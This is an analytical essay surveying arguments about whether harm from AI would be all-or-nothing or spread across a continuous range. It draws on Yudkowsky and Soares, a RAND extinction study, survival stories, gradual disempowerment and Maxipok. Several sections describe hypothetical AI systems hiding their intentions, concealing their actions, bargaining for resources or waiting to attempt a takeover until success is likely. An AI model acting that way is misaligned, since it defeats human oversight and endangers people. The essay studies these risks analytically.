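Engineers usually learn from failures. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 spacecraft in 1967, NASA found the probable causes, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI, where they argue that developers must align a system before it can kill everyone, and the alignment must still hold once it can. No earlier test fully reproduces those later conditions. They compare this to judging whether a colleague would be a safe dictator by making him mock dictator of a town, where the residents can still overpower him.

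*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book implicitly assumes a sharp threshold between AI that isn't superintelligent and AI that is. If capabilities rise gradually, each system should closely resemble the one before, and people can adjust their methods as they go. A commenter replies that even if progress is gradual, people must still apply what they learn from survivable failures to systems whose failures would kill them.

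Gradual progress helps much less if AI systems wait to attempt a takeover until they are likely to succeed. Suppose that across ten generations of AI, the chance that an attempt would succeed rises from 5% to 95% in equal steps. If the first generation makes an attempt, people have a 95% chance of surviving and learning from it. If every generation waits until its chance is above 90%, the first attempt comes from the tenth, and people have only a 5% chance of surviving. Gradual progress would then help mainly if people could detect hidden intentions before an attack.

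A permanent failure also need not be total. An AI system might control every government forever and leave most people alive. The argument needs its last premise to get from a permanent loss of control to the death of everyone.

### No reason to stop at partial harm

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people would have two reasons to kill them. First, it could use the energy and materials in the biosphere as well as those elsewhere, including the sun's. Second, people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival.

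The share of its resources that an AI would directly give up by sparing people could be tiny. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky considers an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors. It would lose about 0.000000045% of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault wouldn't hand over just because he could afford it.

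The same figure can also support the conclusion that an AI would spare people. An AI that cared about human survival even a billionth as much as about all the sun's energy would let sunlight reach Earth, if giving up that sunlight were the only drawback. The danger of a rival could matter much more. If sparing people created a one-in-a-million chance that the AI would lose everything, the expected loss would be about 2,200 times the value of the sunlight. But an AI that could watch people closely might reduce that danger without killing them.

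The dispute therefore depends on whether AI systems would care about people slightly or not at all. In the online resources for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even slight concern is unlikely and that people wouldn't be useful trading partners, because they are almost never the most efficient way to do anything. A reply to Soares's essay gives "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, which would leave the outcome for humanity after a takeover very uncertain. Yudkowsky and Soares "mostly expect" superintelligence to kill everyone, but they can't rule out that it would preserve people's brains or keep records of them, which would be survival only in a limited sense.

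People would have more to offer before a takeover, while they could still resist. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill recommends training AI systems to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work, and enabling people and AI systems to sign credible contracts.

A risk-averse AI system may accept a small share of the world's resources rather than gamble on seizing them all. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of seizing everything and would get nothing if it failed. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it will refuse an offer of 1%. If it values them by their square root, the offer is worth 0.1 and the gamble only 0.05, so it will accept. With a 20% chance of success, the smallest offer it would accept is 4%, and with a 90% chance it is 81%. Bargains can therefore produce any division of resources between the extremes. But if either side can break the agreement once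 it is strong enough, the bargain only postpones the contest.

### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

In 2025, three researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the study's lead author, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They assumed that an AI would try to kill off humanity and asked only whether it could succeed using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change.

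They concluded that a nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too widely dispersed, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. They considered pathogens a plausible threat, but one that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. AI would have difficulty reaching communities that isolated themselves. If 0.1% of people escaped infection, 8 million would survive a disease that killed everyone it infected.

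Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, because some habitable places would remain. But a few hundred megatons of much more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The team found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: that objective, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. They thought someone could plausibly create such a system, perhaps by accident, but that extinction would take a sustained effort. This makes a single strike that kills everyone less likely, and disasters that kill most of humanity, but not all, more plausible.

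The study says much less about what would happen after a takeover. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a critique by the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that a more intelligent system could use methods other than the three in the study. It also argues that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction does. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI with permanent control could take as long as it liked to kill the survivors, or leave them alive. RAND's findings about physical difficulty don't show which it would do.

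### How humanity might survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the case for catastrophe to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each of their four "survival stories", one premise fails. The survivors fare much better in some stories than in others.

| Survival story | Premise that fails | What could happen to people |
|---|---|---|
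| Technical plateau: the science is too hard | AI becomes extremely powerful | Only harms from less powerful AI |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | AI becomes extremely powerful | Little harm if debate leads to the ban, but perhaps millions of deaths if a disaster does |
| Alignment: AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity | Extremely powerful AI destroys humanity | Anything from flourishing to confinement in a refuge |
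| Oversight: people detect and disable dangerous AI | Extremely powerful AI destroys humanity | Little harm if people always act in time, or serious damage if they act late |

"Alignment" here requires only that AI systems have no reason to destroy humanity. They might be interested only in mathematics, or rule the world and leave people in something like a wildlife refuge. People might also escape to other planets. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of meaningful choice as destruction, but not the loss of political control alone. A comfortable life under an AI government therefore counts as a survival story, although many people would call it a catastrophe.

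A ban could follow from public debate, persuasion by AI systems themselves, or an accident. Larger accidents are less likely but more likely to lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if AI killed half of humanity, the survivors would surely agree to one. Smaller accidents might not be enough, especially if people could blame human error or fix the faulty feature. Cappelen and colleagues note that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but that cars kill more than a million people a year and haven't been banned. Yudkowsky and Soares are more doubtful about learning from disasters. They point out that COVID-19 didn't lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts couldn't rule out a laboratory leak.

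Cappelen and colleagues want humanity to survive for thousands of years, which is an especially demanding goal for oversight. If the chance of a fatal failure were 0.1% every year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one in 3,000 years would be 95%.

One way to estimate p(doom) is to multiply the chances that each of the four protections fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. It rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance of working, and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. The method is useful for showing how confident an optimist must be in the protections, but it gives only the probability of destruction and treats all survival as a single outcome.

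Accounting for the survivors' condition can make the outcomes look much less all-or-nothing. If each protection has a 50% chance of success, the four survival stories have probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, leaving a 6.25% chance of destruction. Suppose half of the bans follow a disaster that kills millions, and half of the alignment stories leave people confined. The chance of survival with severe harm is then 18.75%, three times the chance of destruction. The two premises allow this because neither specifies what happens if it is false.

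### Can preventing small failures cause a large one?

Safety measures might themselves remove moderate harms from the distribution of outcomes. Cappelen, Josh Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, describe a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent a fall, but it will help her climb to a height from which a fall would kill her, so the onlooker should refuse.

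They apply the same reasoning to AI, with "failure" meaning an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people:

1. A failure will certainly happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the world worse.

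It follows that we shouldn't provide safety measures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present this as a puzzle. Anyone who rejects the conclusion should be able to say which premise is false.

Suppose, for example, that a failure in the first year would kill 10,000 people, that each year of delay multiplies the deaths by ten until a failure would kill everyone, and that the first failure ends AI development. The table shows how the distribution of harm differs between a 50% chance of failure each year, a constant 10% chance, and a 10% chance that halves every year.

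| Deaths in the first failure | 50% a year | 10% a year | 10%, halving yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1 million | 87.5% | 27.1% | 16.6% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 10.9% | 19.8% | 1.8% |
| Everyone | 1.6% | 53.1% | 0.3% |
| No failure ever | 0% | 0% | 81.3% |

Reducing the annual risk of failure from 50% to a constant 10% makes extinction over 30 times as likely, because the first failure tends to come later. If the risk keeps halving instead, extinction becomes less likely than without the safety measures, and most futures contain no failure.

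The third case corresponds to the reply that Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne call Optimism, which holds that safety can improve faster than danger grows, so failure isn't certain. They give three reasons to doubt it. Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the board. And even if AI improves safety and danger equally on average, danger will sometimes get ahead. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will fall smoothly, but they don't establish that failure is certain.

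Another reply, Mitigation, is to limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it, as a net would if the climber fell. This rejects the premise that failures of more powerful systems must be worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that mitigation depends on the same fallible people and equipment, and that some damage, such as death, is irreversible. They concede that some measures both prevent and soften failures. For example, handles on the rock face would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did.

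The replies they group as Holism consider the consequences beyond the first failure. One reply is that people learn more from a more serious failure. They respond that the same argument against safety applies to each later attempt, but admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks the larger failure would end AI development forever. Another reply is that AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe, which they consider far too speculative to rely on.

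The remaining form of Holism shows that preventing a small failure can make the first failure worse while reducing the total harm. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne agree that we should save the village, but reply that with AI, the later disasters aren't certain, and an early one might prompt precautions that prevent them. Whether to prevent a small failure then depends on how much that failure would reduce the chance of a larger one, which they accept is a complicated question.

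## Which arguments imply a continuous range of harm?

Most ways for AI to cause harm don't involve a contest for control of the world. People can use AI systems to steal or kill, and systems can fail by accident. The damage then depends on the attacker's skill and aims, on how many people or machines the attack or failure can reach, and on how badly the defences fail. Because these factors can vary separately, a single incident could do almost any amount of harm.

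Suppose attackers find a flaw in software that 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 organisations use. When they strike, 1%, 10% or 100% of those organisations have yet to fix it, and each victim loses $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000. If every value is equally likely and the three factors are independent, the total loss has this distribution:

| Total loss | Probability |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3.7% |
| $100,000 | 11.1% |
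| $1 million | 22.2% |
| $10 million | 25.9% |
| $100 million | 22.2% |
| $1 billion | 11.1% |
| $10 billion | 3.7% |

The most likely loss is $10 million, but the average is $507 million, and the worst case accounts for almost three-quarters of that average. As the number of independent factors grows, their product approaches a log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed.

The middle of the range can disappear if the factors rise and fall together. If the attacker's skill determined all three, the only possible losses would be $10,000, $10 million and $10 billion. Shared software can also make many defences fail at once. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point to the worms (self-spreading programs) that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and warn that a flaw in one widely used AI model could expose every product built on it.

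Accidents vary in size for similar reasons. An AI agent that deletes the wrong files might erase data on one laptop or a hospital's records. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale, though they consider that concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident.

### Small, large and extreme attacks

Harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks could range from minor to extreme, with many possibilities in between. In a small attack, a thief tricks one employee with a convincing email and uses the stolen password until the company changes it. In a large one, a program spreads through common software and shuts down thousands of businesses. Kapoor and Narayanan note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that early internet worms caused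 billions of dollars in damage. In an extreme attack, power grids in several countries might fail for long enough that people died for lack of clean water, heating or medical care. The harm would depend on how well each grid was defended and how good each hospital's backup power was.

Attacks that spread by themselves can produce a power law. Suppose the number of victims starts at one and grows exponentially at rate g, while defenders have the same chance of stopping the attack at every moment, at an average rate of λ. The chance that the attack reaches more than x victims is then

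P(X > x) = x^(−λ/g).

The tail index is the speed of the defence divided by the speed of the attack. If the number of victims doubles every day and defenders have a 50% chance of stopping the attack each day, the index is 1. The attack then has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding 1,000 victims and a 1-in-a-million chance of exceeding a million.

A small biological attack might fail or make a few people ill. A large one might start a regional epidemic, and an extreme one might start a pandemic that kills many millions. AI may make information easier to find, but Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill.

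Contagion introduces a threshold at R = 1, where R is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one case reaches 1/(1 − R) people on average, or ten people if R is 0.9. Roe and Baker's equation for warming has the same form. If R is 1.5 and nobody changes their behaviour, in a standard epidemic model a pandemic infects about 58% of the population, unless the outbreak dies out by chance at the start.

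Infections could cluster into small outbreaks and pandemics. But people change their behaviour, governments respond at different speeds, and diseases differ in how many of the infected they kill. These factors would produce outcomes across much of the range between the clusters, especially if we measure harm in deaths.

### Gradual damage and sudden collapse

Even if AI incidents vary continuously in severity, outcomes for humanity may not, because the damage from many incidents can build up. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two routes to existential catastrophe. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse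 from which it can't recover.

Kasirzadeh compares the two routes using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect each other. She follows a disturbance through four stages:

1. Something goes wrong in one place, such as a bug in an AI model.
2. The effects spread to other parts of the system that depend on it.
3. The effects grow, because errors feed further errors or because each failure overloads the next part.
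4. The system passes a tipping point and changes state.

She applies this to the economy, politics and the military, which also affect one another. For example, a government might increase surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with more surveillance, with each round weakening democratic institutions.

On the decisive route, a single superintelligent system causes the disturbance. It is connected to almost everything, and each resource it gains makes it harder to stop. On the accumulative route, many AI systems each damage a particular group of institutions. Problems in one group then worsen problems in others, and society gradually loses its ability to correct itself.

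Kasirzadeh's example, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, riots break out, distrust prevents a coordinated response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

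The causes in this story build up over years, but much of the harm arrives at once. For example, suppose ten power stations each carry one unit of load, and one fails. The other nine share its load equally, so each must now carry 1.11 units. If every station has 12% spare capacity, the damage stops at one station. If spare capacity has slipped to 10%, all ten fail. This small drop in spare capacity multiplies the damage by ten, and no level of spare capacity would make exactly five stations fail.

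That gap exists because the stations are identical. If five had 5% spare capacity and the other five could each carry 2.5 units, the failure of one weak station would bring down the other four weak ones, but the five stronger stations would keep running. Accumulated damage leads to all-or-nothing outcomes only if most of society is fragile at the same time.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and cites the worldwide disruption from COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread everywhere, but not that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered. Her argument therefore makes a stronger case for a global disaster than for an existential one.

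### Can survival stories account for gradual damage?

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticise the four survival stories of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. In their model, humanity is safe if AI reaches a technical plateau. Vredenburgh objects that weaker AI could still make society fragile if enough institutions came to depend on it.

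If each of the four protections has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all four fail and destruction follows is 6.25%. If a technical plateau still left a 10% chance of destruction from accumulated damage, the total would rise to 11.25%.

Vredenburgh also doubts that an accident would lead to a ban in time to prevent this kind of catastrophe. She compares the catastrophe to a financial crisis. Decades of deregulation allowed banks to hold less cash, but a bank that ran short could borrow from others, so early problems didn't lead to stricter rules. The system could withstand shocks until it neared its tipping point. She therefore suggests developing something like the stress tests that central banks use to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock.

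Precaution can fail in a similar way if people judge each new use of AI separately. If 1,000 uses each added an independent 0.01% chance of catastrophe, people might not think any single use was worth stopping, but the combined risk would be about 9.5%.

Vredenburgh would also call it an existential catastrophe if people survived with extremely low wellbeing. Wellbeing comes in degrees, so the probability of such a catastrophe would be the chance of crossing a chosen threshold, as with climate losses.

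### Losing influence by degrees

People might also lose control of the future without any collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people largely because they need them:

- **The economy** needs workers and customers. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output.
- **States** need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.
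- **Culture** needs people to spread it. Ideas that severely harmed the communities that held them have tended to disappear along with those communities.

AI could weaken all three constraints by doing work in place of people, even if no AI system sought power. A company that insisted on close human oversight might lose to a competitor that didn't, and people might stop training for jobs they expected AI to take. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on automated police would have less reason to listen to voters or fear a revolt.

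Trying to fix one problem could worsen another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be comfortable or even rich, but their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Suppose AI makes the economy ten times as large. If people's share of total income falls from 100% to 20%, they are twice as rich as before but have a fifth of the economic influence. If it falls to 5%, they are half as rich as before. Any share in between is possible, and some countries might preserve much more human influence than others.

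Whether people could regain their influence is a separate question from how much they have lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 but treats permanent loss of it as a further condition. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much that institutions wouldn't attempt it. Two societies with almost the same level of human influence could then have very different futures if only one had passed the threshold.

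A simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (2026) shows how sharp such a threshold could be. On a scale where full human capability is close to 1, capability settles at about 0.55 when one parameter is 0.85, but at about 0.10 when it is 0.90. But adding crises to the second case raises the final level to about 0.35 or 0.60, depending on the setting, so the gap is partly a result of leaving crises out of the model.

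Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback loops described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues make things worse, as if society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. This is a little unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues explain that resistance might fail because companies could use their growing wealth to influence both politics and public opinion. But they don't show that resistance would fail everywhere, and partial success would leave people with partial influence. Resistance could also cause harm. Jedlička argues that the expectation of extremely powerful AI could alone lead to major social conflict.

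### Can institutions adapt in time?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and they don't think it will escape human control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to use those products, each of which takes time. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. The program AlphaZero learned games in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because mistakes on real roads are so dangerous.

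On this view, slow adoption limits the harm from accidents. Organisations test a system on less important work before they trust it with more important work, so they find many faults while mistakes still do little harm. Regulators can also respond to early failures. The self-driving car company Cruise, for example, lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had been more cautious.

Narayanan and Kapoor still expect serious harms, such as job losses, inequality and mass surveillance. They compare these to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks, but think the harms are unlikely to be existential. They leave military AI out of their analysis and call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning we don't know whether the true risk is zero. Someone could therefore accept their account of ordinary harms and still give some probability to a separate, all-or-nothing process.

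Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. Even if AI discovered drugs much faster, clinical trials would still take years. They see this as a reason to improve the trials as well as to expect delay. They also argue that resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, must become central to managing AI risks.

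Fast, capable agents might outrun this adjustment. An agent that could redesign a company's work might remove some of the delays that slowed the adoption of electricity, and competition could force other companies to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that adoption could be too fast for regulators to intervene, though in 2025 they had seen no examples of this in high-stakes work. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, which suggests that AI companies, at least, can adapt quickly. But Kapoor and colleagues report that, in their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

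Slow adoption offers much less protection against misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change. The severity of attacks depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The formula for a spreading attack shows how much speed could matter. In this table, defenders always have a 50% chance of stopping the attack each day.

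| Number of victims doubles every | Tail index | More than 1,000 victims | More than 1 million victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 12 hours | 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 6 hours | 0.25 | 18% | 3.2% |

An attack that spreads four times as fast is over 30,000 times as likely to reach a million victims. If defenders also became four times as fast, they would cancel this effect, so resilience matters most for the largest attacks.

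Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own systems, which they can access more deeply than attackers can. They think restricting the best models would gain at most a few months, because freely available models aren't far behind. But they worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, many of which have weak defences. These organisations would have to adopt better defences through the same slow process that delays their other uses of AI, so the delay that protects people from accidents could leave them more exposed to attacks.

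### The shape of each threat

The first three threats in this table concern the severity of single incidents, and the other three concern the overall outcome for humanity.

| Threat | Shape that the argument supports | Assumption that would change the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Continuous, with a heavy tail | One model runs almost everywhere, so a single fault either does little or affects everyone |
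| Cyberattacks | Continuous, with a heavy tail | Defences share the same weakness, so an attack either fails or reaches nearly every target |
| Biological attacks | Small outbreaks and pandemics, with many cases in between | Public responses have little effect, which would leave two clearer clusters |
| Accumulated damage | All-or-nothing if fragile institutions collapse together | Institutions differ enough in resilience for a collapse to stop partway |
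| Gradual disempowerment | Continuous loss of wealth and influence | Societies that pass a threshold lose almost all influence and can't regain it |
| AI takeover | All-or-nothing | AI systems accept lasting bargains, attack too early, or care enough about people to leave them some resources |

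## Are all futures without a catastrophe about equally good?

On the all-or-nothing view, catastrophes are about equally bad and futures without a catastrophe are about equally good. The arguments about takeover, attacks and gradual decline mostly concern the bad outcomes. But if futures without a catastrophe differ greatly in value, anyone who looks only at the probability of catastrophe will overlook many ways to improve the future.

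Futures are scored here by the value of the whole long-run future, with extinction at zero. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defines these scores using gambles. If a 50–50 gamble between the best achievable future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of some other future, then the best future is more than twice as good as that other future.

### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which says that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule treats a barely acceptable future and a wonderful one as equally good.

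*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against Maxipok, which it restates as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near the best overall must also be near the best at reducing existential risk. For example, Maxipok might require an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible benefit to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible benefit from reducing that risk.

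MacAskill and Assadi accept that this would follow from Dichotomy, given some fairly innocuous assumptions. In their precise version, Dichotomy is the claim that the difference intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be close to either zero or some high value, and that nothing we do can move the outcome outside those two clusters. The second part doesn't follow from the first, because the future might look bimodal today and still be open to changes that would put it in the middle.

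### Two ways to improve the future

To compare the two kinds of benefit, MacAskill and Assadi measure an action x against a baseline b, in which we waste the time or money. P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we take the action, and K_x is the average value of the future if we take it and avoid catastrophe. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline. The action's gain in expected value is

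(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

They call the first term *existential impact*, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is *trajectory impact*, the gain from making the other futures better.

In their main example, small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove the risk. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

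| | No world government | World government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 99% | 100% |
| Average value if humanity survives | 1 | 0.95 |
| Expected value | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Following Maxipok would mean choosing the world government, even though it makes the future worse by 0.04 (an existential impact of +0.01 plus a trajectory impact of −0.05).

The example also shows how narrow the good cluster would have to be for maxipok to be reliable. If surviving futures differed in value by only 2%, they would look like a single spike on a graph. Yet a policy that removed a 1% risk of extinction could do more harm than good if it also moved us from the best of these futures to the worst. The same 2% would hardly matter for a policy that removed a 20% risk. Maxipok is therefore reliable only if the differences between surviving futures are small compared with the reductions in risk we can achieve,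 not just compared with the difference between survival and extinction.

The formula also gives every existential catastrophe a value of zero, although a future full of suffering could be much worse than extinction. OscarD (2024), in *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, sketches three distributions of future value. The priority is to prevent very bad futures or make them less bad if they are fairly likely, to prevent extinction if it is likely and futures without extinction are all moderately good, and to make good futures better if bad ones are unlikely and good ones vary enormously. OscarD knows of no particularly strong arguments for any of these distributions and thinks the choice among them rests largely on intuition.

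### Do surviving societies converge?

MacAskill and Assadi take Bostrom's remark about good enough civilisations to mean that a civilisation that could achieve, say, 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. They compare a civilisation to an object that passes a planet and either escapes its gravity or falls in.

One argument for convergence is that people run out of selfish uses for money sooner than moral ones. A person might value selfish spending logarithmically and moral spending linearly, but care so little about morality that their first million dollars all go on selfish things. Every dollar after that does more for their goals if it goes to a moral cause, so if they had a billion dollars, they would give 99.9% of it to moral causes. If future people are immensely rich, they could devote most of the world's resources to moral causes even if their moral concern is weak.

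MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires have no limit. A person might want to live as long as possible or to collect star systems, and many people might each want to be the richest. People who spend resources on moral goals can also choose the wrong ones, such as building endless temples to a favourite god. A single immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing any argument that could change their mind.

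A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good, suggests that people who want to do whatever is right would share their evidence and come to similar views. But sharing evidence wouldn't settle a disagreement between people with fixed aims, such as one who wants to help chickens and another who wants to help cows. Dichotomy requires only that surviving futures be about equally good, so it could hold even if people converged on a mistaken view and those futures fell short of the best possible.

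In *Beyond Maxipok*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a different reason to expect a cluster. A civilisation must get many decisions right to come close to the best future, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Great futures therefore come from a process that makes good decisions systematically, and such a process will probably get nearly everything right.

How well this works depends on how reliable the process is. In the table, a civilisation makes 20 independent decisions, and each mistake halves the value of its future.

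| Share of the best possible value | Each decision 50% likely to be right | 90% likely | 99% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.0001% | 12% | 82% |
| 10% to 50% | 0.13% | 75% | 18% |
| Less than 10% | 99.9% | 13% | 0.004% |

If careless civilisations were right 50% of the time and very careful ones 99% of the time, a mixture of the two would form two fairly clear clusters. Civilisations that were right 90% of the time would fall between them. Cotton-Barratt expects a good process to protect and improve itself, which suggests that few civilisations would stay at 90%. But he admits that nobody yet understands what such a process requires, and that a thoughtful dictatorship could be just as stable and still miss what is valuable.

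MacAskill and Assadi doubt whether nearly all survivors would aim for the same near-best future and succeed, but these doubts don't imply that great futures are unlikely. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. Similarly, people might deliberately aim for a near-best future.

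### Is there a limit to how good the future can be?

Surviving futures would also be about equally good if value had a low upper limit and most of them came close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion very happy people, with little suffering, plenty of freedom and a restored natural world. Their intuition is that giving up this utopia for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of a better future would not be justified, however good that future was. If they are right, the common-sense utopia has a large share of the value of the best possible future.

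The limit has to fall within a fairly narrow range, though. It must be low enough that most surviving futures come close to it, but high enough that the present world hasn't already. If the present world were already close to the limit, the future could add little, and there would be much less reason to prioritize it.

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that an upper limit on value may make little practical difference if the universe contains many other civilisations. Our contribution to the total would then be small, and a small enough piece of a curve is almost straight. But this depends on the curve's shape. Suppose other civilisations already contribute 1,000 units of wellbeing and we could add either 5 or 10. If the value of a total w is w/(w + 1), adding 10 makes almost exactly twice as much difference as adding 5, as they suggest. But if the value is tanh(w), their own example of a bounded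 function, adding 10 makes only about 0.005% more difference than adding 5, so the other civilisations reduce the value of both additions without widening the relative gap between them.

Their objection about suffering is more serious. A future with ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad, so badness seems to have no limit even if goodness does. Bad futures would then vary enormously instead of clustering near zero, and they could outweigh all the good ones. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If a utopia in one of them is close to the limit on goodness, while suffering in all of them adds up, then even a tiny probability of the worst case would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, whereas Maxipok assumes it is good.

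The forum commenter who expects people to share their evidence doubts that such futures are likely, because people who could choose to die wouldn't go on living in agony, except perhaps if someone created suffering as a threat. But many beings might not be able to choose death.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

A heavy tail can also support an argument for two clusters. Suppose one use of matter and energy produced over a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call the product of this best use "valorium". A civilisation that devoted its resources to valorium would have an extremely good future, and almost every other future would be worth close to nothing by comparison.

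They warn against defending this view on the grounds that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Almost all possible arrangements of car parts are worthless too, yet General Motors still makes cars. The argument should instead consider how future people are likely to use resources.

The evidence about extreme experiences is thin and points both ways. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests a heavy tail. But people perceive light, sound and weight roughly on a logarithmic scale, and some evidence suggests that pleasure works the same way, which would make the most intense pleasures less extreme.

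MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. If the guarantee seems better, you probably don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best of your own. But people didn't evolve for happiness, so other kinds of mind might be capable of much better experiences, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

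### Divided resources and divided opinion

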